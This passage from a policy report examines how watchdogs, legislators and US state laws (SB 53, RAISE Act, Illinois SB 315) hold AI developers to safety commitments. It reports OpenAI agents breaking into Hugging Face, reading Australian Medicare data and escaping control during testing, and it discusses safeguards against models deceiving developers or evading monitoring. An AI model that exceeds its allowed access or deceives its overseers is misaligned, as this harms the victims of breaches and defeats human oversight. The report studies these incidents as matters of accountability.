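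Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, which lowered its grade from C+ to C in the main table. Another page of the same edition still lists its grade as C+.

A project at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, was more open about the judgement involved in its scoring. Fifteen researchers scored companies' policies against 42 practices in a British government document. They put their spreadsheet online, so readers who disagreed with a score could change it and see the effect on the totals.

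### Google's missing model card

On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for free. It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and the tests it ran. On 3 April, a Google manager told the news site TechCrunch that the company had not published one because it considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

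Fortune took up the story on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google appeared to have broken promises made to the White House, in Seoul and under the G7 code. Google told them that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer when they asked whether the British or American safety institute had tested it.

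Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, three weeks after the release. On 28 April it added that "third party external testers" had taken part, but didn't name them. It published a longer report in late June but still did not say whether any government had been involved.

A member of parliament raised the matter in July, and the minister avoided saying whether Google had complied. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, then had its volunteers email their MPs. On 29 August it published an open letter from 63 parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) asks Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to say when it will publish future safety reports, and to disclose who outside the company tested each model and when.

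Google replied the same day. It told Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the British institute had tested Gemini 2.5. But it told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it in March.

The dispute turned on a few phrases, three from the Seoul text and one from the White House commitments.

| What Google promised | The critics' reading | A reading that favours Google |
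|---|---|---|
| To assess risks "before deploying" a model, and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" (Seoul) | Anyone could use the model, so Google had deployed it. Outside tests should have come first. | Google ran its own tests first, and "as appropriate" lets it decide when to involve outsiders. |
| To explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part (Seoul) | Google would not say whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked. | The text sets no deadline, and Google did eventually answer. |
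| To "publicly report model or system capabilities" and limitations (Seoul) | A report should be available when people start using the model. | The text sets no deadline, and Google published a model card within a month. |
| To publish reports for all major public releases (White House) | The March release was public and major, so it needed a report. | The March release was an experiment, and a report came with the next version. |

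Google has the better argument about outside testing, because the Seoul text clearly leaves the choice to the company. Its argument about the word "experimental" is weak, because a model that anyone can use for free is just as dangerous when its maker calls it experimental. PauseAI also says the April version was essentially the same model.

The critics' strongest complaint is about Google's silence on government testing. The company had promised to explain who took part, and it could have answered the reporters in one sentence, as it did more than four months later. But even here Google has a defence, because the promise set no deadline. The critics made a stronger case that Google had defeated the purpose of its promises than that it had broken their exact wording.

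Other developers besides Google also fell short. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool weeks late and published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. But Google DeepMind was a natural target for British parliamentarians because its headquarters are in London.

By contrast, when Google launched its next major release, Gemini 3, in November 2025, it published a model card, said it had given the British institute early access, and named several outside firms that had assessed the model. This met much of the letter's third demand, although Google did not say when each test took place.

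The letter may have contributed, but Google also had legal reasons to change. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025, and California had passed SB 53 in September. The change was incomplete. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found Google's model cards less detailed than those of its closest rivals, and one of the institute's experts complained that Google had no formal audit.

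### Do scores change what companies do?

Publicity seems to work best when the problem is specific, well documented and easy to fix. OpenAI dropped its threat to departing employees' shares soon after Vox published the terms. Google's model card appeared a week after Fortune's article, though Google had already said one was coming. Neither company had to delay a model or give up much money.

There is less evidence that grades have made companies safer. Eight companies appear in both of the latest editions of the AI Safety Index. Seven scored lower in July 2026 than in December 2025, and only Meta improved. Their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39 on a scale where a C is worth 2. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

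Grading also did not stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

Researchers from Stanford and other American universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their main models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The early rise suggests that companies can disclose more when outsiders track them. The later fall doesn't prove that the same companies became more secretive, because the researchers added new questions and new companies in 2025.

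Scoring companies has persuaded some of them to answer questions. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called it a win for transparency that five leading companies had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. Five of the nine companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

Scores may have more effect through the people who use them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, mentions the Seoul tracker, so the work of one small nonprofit reached officials in many countries. Wang and colleagues also cite research on an older index that rates technology companies on their users' rights. The research found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use in their campaigns.

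No one has compared companies that receive scores with similar companies that don't. This would be difficult because the indexes cover nearly every leading developer. Without such a comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of a bad grade from that of a new law, a summit deadline or a competitor's decision.

A bad grade alone also does a developer little harm. Anthropic can keep first place with a C+ as long as its rivals do worse, and customers who want the most capable model may never look at the grades. Campaigners can have more effect by taking their findings to someone with legal powers. The Midas Project did this when it alleged that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke California law, and several groups did it over OpenAI's restructuring.

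### Who pays the critics

Most of these critics want more than the enforcement of existing promises. PauseAI wants development to stop, so it has a reason to read an ambiguous pledge strictly. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI. Its index gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organised, although no company promised in Seoul to support such a ban. The index also gives credit for answering the institute's own survey.

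The institute says it chose its experts for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest. They include Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, and Sneha Revanur, who runs a youth campaign for AI regulation. People who are already worried about AI may grade more harshly than others, even if they have no financial stake in the result.

Most of the institute's money comes from outside the companies it grades. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $665 million in 2021. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, long before he founded xAI, and xAI still didn't get a good grade.

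News organisations also have financial ties to developers. Vox's parent company agreed to license its articles to OpenAI in the same month that Vox exposed OpenAI's exit terms, and The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. The Vox story suggests that such ties don't always prevent critical reporting, though nobody can count the stories that editors decided not to run.

Bias matters less when readers can check the evidence. Google did not deny that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, so PauseAI's motives are irrelevant to that point. Wang and colleagues published all 480 final scores with their reasons, so anyone can challenge an individual score. Readers have much less evidence to check when an unnamed expert gives a company a D for "existential safety".

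Critics who don't depend on a developer for their salary or for access to its models are harder to silence than employees or safety institutes. But companies can still make criticism expensive. OpenAI, which can spend far more on lawyers than a small watchdog can, subpoenaed The Midas Project and several other nonprofits in 2025 as part of its legal fight with Musk, and asked about their funding.

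## Legislators overseeing governments and companies

Legislators can seek evidence from companies and question ministers about what they promised at a summit, all without passing a law. A committee of the US Congress, for example, can send OpenAI a subpoena, which is a legal order to hand over evidence. A watchdog group ordinarily can't, although OpenAI has used subpoenas to ask its critics about their funding.

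### What they can demand

| Tool | Used on a government | Used on a company |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | British ministers are expected to reply, but can avoid the point. Members of Congress send letters, which officials often ignore. | A legislator can write to a company, which need not answer. |
| Hearing | British ministers attend by convention. Congress can subpoena officials, though presidents often resist. | A committee can summon people who are in its own country. It can't reach an executive who stays abroad. |
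| Demand for documents | The House of Commons can order ministers to hand over papers. Congress can subpoena them. | Congress can subpoena an American company and go to court. British and Australian committees have little hold over papers kept abroad. |
| Committee report | The British government should reply within two months, but need not agree. | No duty to reply. |
| Budget | Congress can fund an agency, cut it or attach conditions. The Commons nearly always approves what ministers ask for. | Works only through contracts and subsidies. |

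A subpoena from the US Congress is a serious threat because a court can enforce it. In 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to take the classified-advertising website Backpage to court for defying one. A judge ordered the company to comply, and investigators published their findings in January 2017, more than a year after they issued the subpoena.

British parliamentary committees can formally summon anyone in the country, but Parliament has no practical way to punish a refusal. Dominic Cummings, who had run the main campaign for Brexit, refused to appear before one in 2018. The Commons found him in contempt in 2019, and he became the prime minister's chief adviser a few months later.

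Foreign executives are even harder to reach. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee in 2018. The committee did obtain internal Facebook emails, because the head of another American company had them with him on a visit to London. It then published them, although a Californian court had sealed them.

That case points to an advantage legislators have over an employee with damaging documents. British courts can't punish a committee for publishing a company's secrets, or a witness for what she tells the committee. A witness who is an engineer from San Francisco would still have to worry about American courts.

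### The thresholds that nobody set

The UK government announced the Seoul ministerial statement of 22 May 2024 as an agreement by 27 countries to develop shared risk thresholds. The statement's wording, which the Australian Government reproduces, is more cautious. Ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris.

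The British government that co-hosted the summit called a general election the same day and lost it six weeks later. France then organised the Paris summit around other subjects. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says the meeting was supposed to build on the promises made in Seoul but "ignored them entirely". Britain complained that the Paris statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance, but the 27 governments do not appear to have published shared thresholds by December 2026.

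In January 2026 the British government answered a legislator's written question about whether it had defined a level of dangerous capability, for example in chemical or biological weapons, that would trigger government action. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the technology department, replied that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence managed those risks between them, according to Parallel Parliament. He said his own department "does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in risk domains owned by other departments".

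The question was about the whole government, but the answer didn't say whether any threshold existed. To pursue it, a legislator would have had to ask four other departments. The question also didn't mention the Seoul statement, so the minister didn't have to explain what had happened to it.

Ten months later, a report on AI safety by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, starting with the failure to define harms and acceptable risks. Developers had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but according to the Society for Computers and Law, the evidence showed that each company applied its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had met it.

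Legislators could notice this failure without technical knowledge, since anyone could see that the Paris summit had passed without proposals. But they had no reason to pursue it. Twenty-seven governments had made the promise jointly, so each could say it was waiting for the others, and few voters had heard of the promise.

### The bill that Britain promised

The Labour party's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Keeping this promise to British voters would have given legal force to much of what companies had pledged abroad. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the planned law would make developers' voluntary agreements binding. The government then put off both the bill and a consultation on it.

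Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has up to 12 members from both Houses, opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. At the last, on 25 February 2026, members questioned Narayan and executives from Meta and Microsoft on subjects from child safety to existential risk. The companies told the committee they would welcome more consistent rules around the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

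The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator with strong sanctions. The committee found that British law mostly applies once an AI system is in use, so it burdens users more than developers. Regulators can't test a system before its release or block one that is too dangerous. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the committee also wanted to prohibit certain uses of AI and the development of very powerful systems such as superintelligence, with details to be settled after a public consultation.

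Most of the report concerns discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions that an AI system has helped to make. Victims can describe these harms to a committee, including women in sexualised deepfakes and workers whom software has wrongly flagged for discipline. The committee's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, urges Britain to keep a leading role at the summits and to join international declarations on AI safety. A government can meet that request more easily than a request to explain what it has done about the declarations it already supports.

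The government missed its two-month deadline to reply. Privacy International, a campaign group that had given evidence to the inquiry, joined others in writing to the prime minister to complain, according to its *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The government replied later in November but did not commit to a bill, a regulator or a basis in law for the AI Security Institute. Ministers would keep the current rules under review, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

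By then Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of MPs who chair other committees, and warned that AI systems that improve themselves without human direction could bring "a dangerous tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and had the AI Security Institute publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. The MPs' questions may not have prompted either step, since leaders often save announcements for such occasions, but the public could now read the institute's warning to him.

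Burnham's main proposal was another international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Under the compact, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how they manage them. The companies had already promised in Seoul to be open about much of this. Almost two and a half years after taking office, Labour had still not produced its bill, and backbenchers were introducing their own. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill as the latest of several. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

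### Senator Hawley's sixteen questions

American legislators have mostly questioned companies. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August. The company supplied only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI had let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spend six days examining the agents' behaviour. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, told Altman that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for publishing the records.

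On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He wrote to Altman with 16 questions to answer by 1 October. He asked why OpenAI had kept testing after it saw signs of "rogue AI activity", and requested a list of every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment, a public server or another outside system.

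Hawley mainly accused OpenAI of continuing the tests although it knew what its agents were doing, which he called "reckless". He cited the outside researchers, but they hadn't determined when OpenAI found out. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that the researchers mainly studied activity from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. They also couldn't query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. Hawley acknowledged these limits and gave them as a reason to demand more information. A committee with subpoena power is well placed to find out what a company's managers knew and when, which can't be learned by testing the model.

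OpenAI responded publicly by pointing to the detailed report it had already published. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that response and a separate request from Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, that federal cybersecurity agencies get immediate access to information about OpenAI's models. Van Hollen and Casar were in the minority in their chambers, and minority members can rarely issue subpoenas. Hawley's party was in the majority, but his letter was only a request.

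It is unclear how much OpenAI gave Hawley by his deadline, and there is no clear evidence that his letter changed how the company tests its models. California's lawsuit made public a striking figure on the subject he had asked about, that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, dismisses the investigation as a mild concession to public anger. Congress's record still gives that criticism some support. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, and Congress did little in response.

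### OpenAI apologises in Sydney

Australia's parliament had much less power over OpenAI than Congress did, but it got a senior executive to answer questions in public. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal and read unpublished statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The company found out in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address.

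The joint select committee on AI held its hearing on 6 October. Altman declined to appear, but Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew in from the United States and began with an apology. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

In answer to members' questions, Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company hadn't sent its email. He said a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power now went to making its models behave as intended. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

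Kwon also said that OpenAI would start notifying victims immediately, even with partial information, and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He said it now monitored models in real time during testing, with an alarm if one misused the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his claim that this had let the company alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

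That alert came the week before the hearing, so the hearing can't have caused the change, although the prospect of one may have helped. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had already made the breach public and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. The committee mainly got OpenAI's explanation and promises on the record, where a journalist or minister can quote them after the next incident. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. An Australian parliamentary committee has proposed compulsory incident reports, which would cover such breaches.

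OpenAI had good reasons to cooperate with a committee that couldn't compel its chief executive to attend. Australia's government was keen to attract American AI companies, and it had set up a task force and begun to consider new rules. The breach also had an obvious victim, a health system that Australians value highly. The committee would have found it much harder to press a developer that had only failed to publish a safety framework.

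### Why legislators rarely follow through

Legislators often can't tell whether an answer is good. To judge Kwon's figure for computing power, a member would need to know what OpenAI counted as safety work and how much it had done before. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. The members had no independent way to check this. The US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment to help with such questions, but stopped funding it in 1995.

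Committees can bring in outside experts. The human rights committee appointed a law professor as its adviser, and the Commons business committee heard from former employees of AI companies, who described contracts and financial incentives that discourage staff from speaking up. But these experts usually leave when the inquiry ends, and a pledge to withhold dangerous models may need checking for many years.

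Legislators may get little credit for that checking, because nothing happens when it succeeds and they face another election within a few years. A hearing after a break-in, by contrast, gets them on the evening news. This helps explain why Hawley and the Australian committee questioned OpenAI about hacked computers, and why no similar hearing seems to have followed when eight signatories missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework. The 63 British parliamentarians who wrote to Google about its missing safety report were an exception, but a campaign group had organised them.

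Party loyalty is a greater obstacle when the government itself has broken the promise. The Commons can force ministers to hand over documents. In December 2018 it voted 311 to 293 to find them in contempt for withholding legal advice on Brexit, and they published it the next day. But that government had no majority. Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats in 2024, so more than 80 of its MPs would have had to vote with the opposition to defeat the government.

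Governing-party MPs are more willing to criticise ministers in a committee report because it can't bring the government down. Seven of the business committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, and in November 2026 the committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers have until mid-January 2027 to reply.

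## Laws that turn safety pledges into duties

Three American states have passed laws that require AI developers to do part of what they promised in Seoul, while British MPs are still asking for an AI safety bill. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. The laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they are following it, but none of them defines how safe a model must be.

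A legislature that works this way leaves the company to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and the state can fine the company for breaking its own rule. Companies also find it hard to oppose a law that requires what they say they already do. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that copied industry practice became law. In 2024, for example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

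### What SB 53 requires

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, but smaller companies that train models above the law's computing threshold have some duties too. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. They include how the company sets risk thresholds, protects its model weights and manages the dangers of using its own models internally. The company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a thin framework might satisfy the law.

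SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved whenever they release a new or substantially changed model. This rule would have shortened the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose model card Google published three weeks late, because Google would have had to publish a summary on the day of release if the law had been in force and had covered the model. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes it available for others to use, even if it calls the release "experimental". The law exempts models that a company shares mainly so that others can evaluate them, but Google would have struggled to claim that exemption for a product it offered free to everyone.

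Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But few incidents count as critical:

- thieves or intruders get at a model's weights, and someone dies or is injured as a result
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured as a result
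- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and makes a catastrophe materially more likely

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

The public will see little of what companies report. California's public records law exempts both incident reports and the summaries of internal risks that large developers send the state, normally every three months. From 2027, the emergency office will give legislators anonymised information about incidents once a year. Voters may therefore not learn which company lost control of a model, although officials will know more than before.

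Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its framework, misleads the public about it, or fails to publish or report what the law requires can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect the fine. Smaller developers also have some duties under the law, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them, so they face no fine for ignoring those duties.

These are small sums for a frontier developer. Suppose a company would earn an extra $100 million by skipping a promised safeguard to release a model early, and that the attorney general has a 50% chance of finding out and winning. The expected fine for one violation is $500,000. California would have to count the breach as 200 violations before the expected fine matched the gain, and SB 53 does not explain how to count them. If a court found that the company broke the law, the loss of customers and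 investors might hurt it more than the fine.

### How the law compares with the Seoul commitments

| Seoul promise | Nearest duty in SB 53 | What the law leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Publish one and comply with it | Most of the content |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Describe how it defines and assesses thresholds | Where to put them |
| Assess risks | Summarise the assessments and results at release | Which tests to run |
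| Hold back a model that stays too dangerous | None, unless the framework contains such a promise | Whether to promise this at all |
| Assign roles and resources | Describe internal governance | How much to spend |
| Be open about implementation | Report at release and make no misleading statements | What to black out as a trade secret or security risk, with a reason |
| Explain outsiders' involvement | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Whether to use any |

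SB 53 has no separate requirement that matches the most important Seoul promise, to hold back a dangerous model. California can enforce a company's halting conditions only if the company has written them down.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated an amendment that replaced the whole text with one that was much closer to California's law and did not include the ban.

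SB 53 also omits several of the "best practices" that the Seoul signatories endorsed, such as helping users recognise AI-generated content. But it adds three things the Seoul text lacked: a duty to report incidents to government, protection for employees who report a breach, and penalties for companies.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois copied much of the law's wording, including its definition of a large developer.

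| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
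| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York had planned much larger fines, of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendment cut them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, says Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

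New York's main addition is a new office inside its Department of Financial Services. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets this office write rules, ask companies for more information and charge large developers for its running costs. Its staff can follow a handful of companies year after year, which few legislators or attorneys general have time to do.

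### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first state to require audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies with the law, including by following its own framework. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a promised test, which watchdog groups and safety institutes might never learn.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires the company to show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including documents it has published only in part. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material departures and recommends improvements. The company has 30 days to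 publish the report with sensitive passages blacked out.

The arrangement has some weak points. The company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The company may also forbid the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. Under the Senate's text, the attorney general receives the redacted report, so may know less about a possible breach than the auditor does. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework but doesn't have to judge whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe.

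Developers influenced these terms. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, lists Anthropic among those whose concerns led to amendments on auditors' qualifications, the audit's content and the protection of company secrets. Legislators also moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028.

California has ordered standards for auditors but does not require developers to hire them, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". These organisations must have technical expertise and must not depend on the companies they assess. If someone later sues a developer over harm, a court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't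 settle the case.

An earlier draft of SB 813 would have gone further by creating a state commission to publish safety standards for auditors to apply, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Illinois requires audits but does not approve the auditors, so developers there might choose an organisation that California has vetted.

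### The first complaint under SB 53

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

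OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. The company's tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

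Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project noted that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

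A court would first have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such excuse for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI would therefore have to show that its reading was right, or that the model met the framework even on the critics' reading. Judges often read an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, but they may be less willing to fine a company for breaking a rule that it could reasonably have understood differently.

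As far as is publicly known, no court has had to choose between these readings. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The complaint had led to no known penalty by December 2026. The Midas Project couldn't sue for a penalty itself, because SB 53 allows only the attorney general to do so.

The law did help the watchdog in one way. Within days of the new model's release, the watchdog could compare OpenAI's framework with its report on the model, both of them public, and accuse the company of breaking the law. Before 2026, the same comparison would only have supported a complaint about a broken promise.

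### A framework that the company can rewrite

OpenAI could avoid a second complaint of this kind by rewriting the disputed passage. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for the justification.

Suppose a company's framework forbids it to release any model that scores above 50 on a test of weapons knowledge, and its new model scores 60. Releasing the model would break the law. But if the company first raised the limit to 70 and published the change with a one-paragraph explanation, it could probably release the model legally. It might also try to change the limit, release the model and publish the change up to 30 days later, though a court could reasonably hold it to the version that was public at the time of release.

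A freeze on changes would be worse, because developers need to update their frameworks as models and tests improve. Even so, a law that punishes companies only for breaking their written commitments gives them a reason to commit to less. It is easier to show that a developer broke a precise limit than a promise to take "appropriate" steps. Many frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor, because it basically requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

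Publication makes it harder for a company to back away from its safety framework. Campaigners and journalists can compare dated versions, and employees can report a major change that the company hasn't justified. New York's rules are slightly stricter, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. But the state's new office has no clear power to reject a framework for being too weak, and neither does any agency in California or Illinois.

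Legislators could also use the same documents to protect developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced that February, would free a developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company could then gain this protection even if its protocol was weak.

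### Attempts to override the states

Opponents of these laws have mostly tried to remove the states' authority over AI altogether. Under **preemption**, federal law displaces state law. Congress could use it to set one national standard, or to cancel state laws without replacing them.

The best argument for a single national law is that developers sell the same models everywhere and shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the state laws an emerging patchwork. But *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, says the same three laws follow a common model. A company can meet all three reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest, so the burden of their differences looks modest so far. It could grow if more states add requirements.

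In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state and territorial attorneys general from both parties urged Congress on 25 November to refuse, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the provision out.

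The attorneys general had their own powers to defend, and they were concerned mainly with harms other than catastrophe. When California's Rob Bonta announced the letter, he spoke of deepfake scams, damage to mental health and chatbots that engage in sexual role-play with children. These harms have identifiable victims in every state, which helps explain why Republicans joined the letter. The coalition had formed largely to protect children and consumers, but it also benefited laws about catastrophic risk.

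President Trump responded in December 2025 with an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the government's lawyers would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act despite the order. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would displace existing and future state ones.

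California and Illinois have prepared for a federal law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Both states would let companies follow suitable federal rules on incident reports instead of their own. Under the Senate's text, Illinois would accept federal rules in place of its own only if they also required independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

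The proposals in Congress would probably fail that test, since even the draft Great American AI Act would let developers ignore their auditors' recommendations. The White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors comes a year before Illinois's, but no attorney general can fine a company for missing that earlier deadline.

### Money for and against regulation

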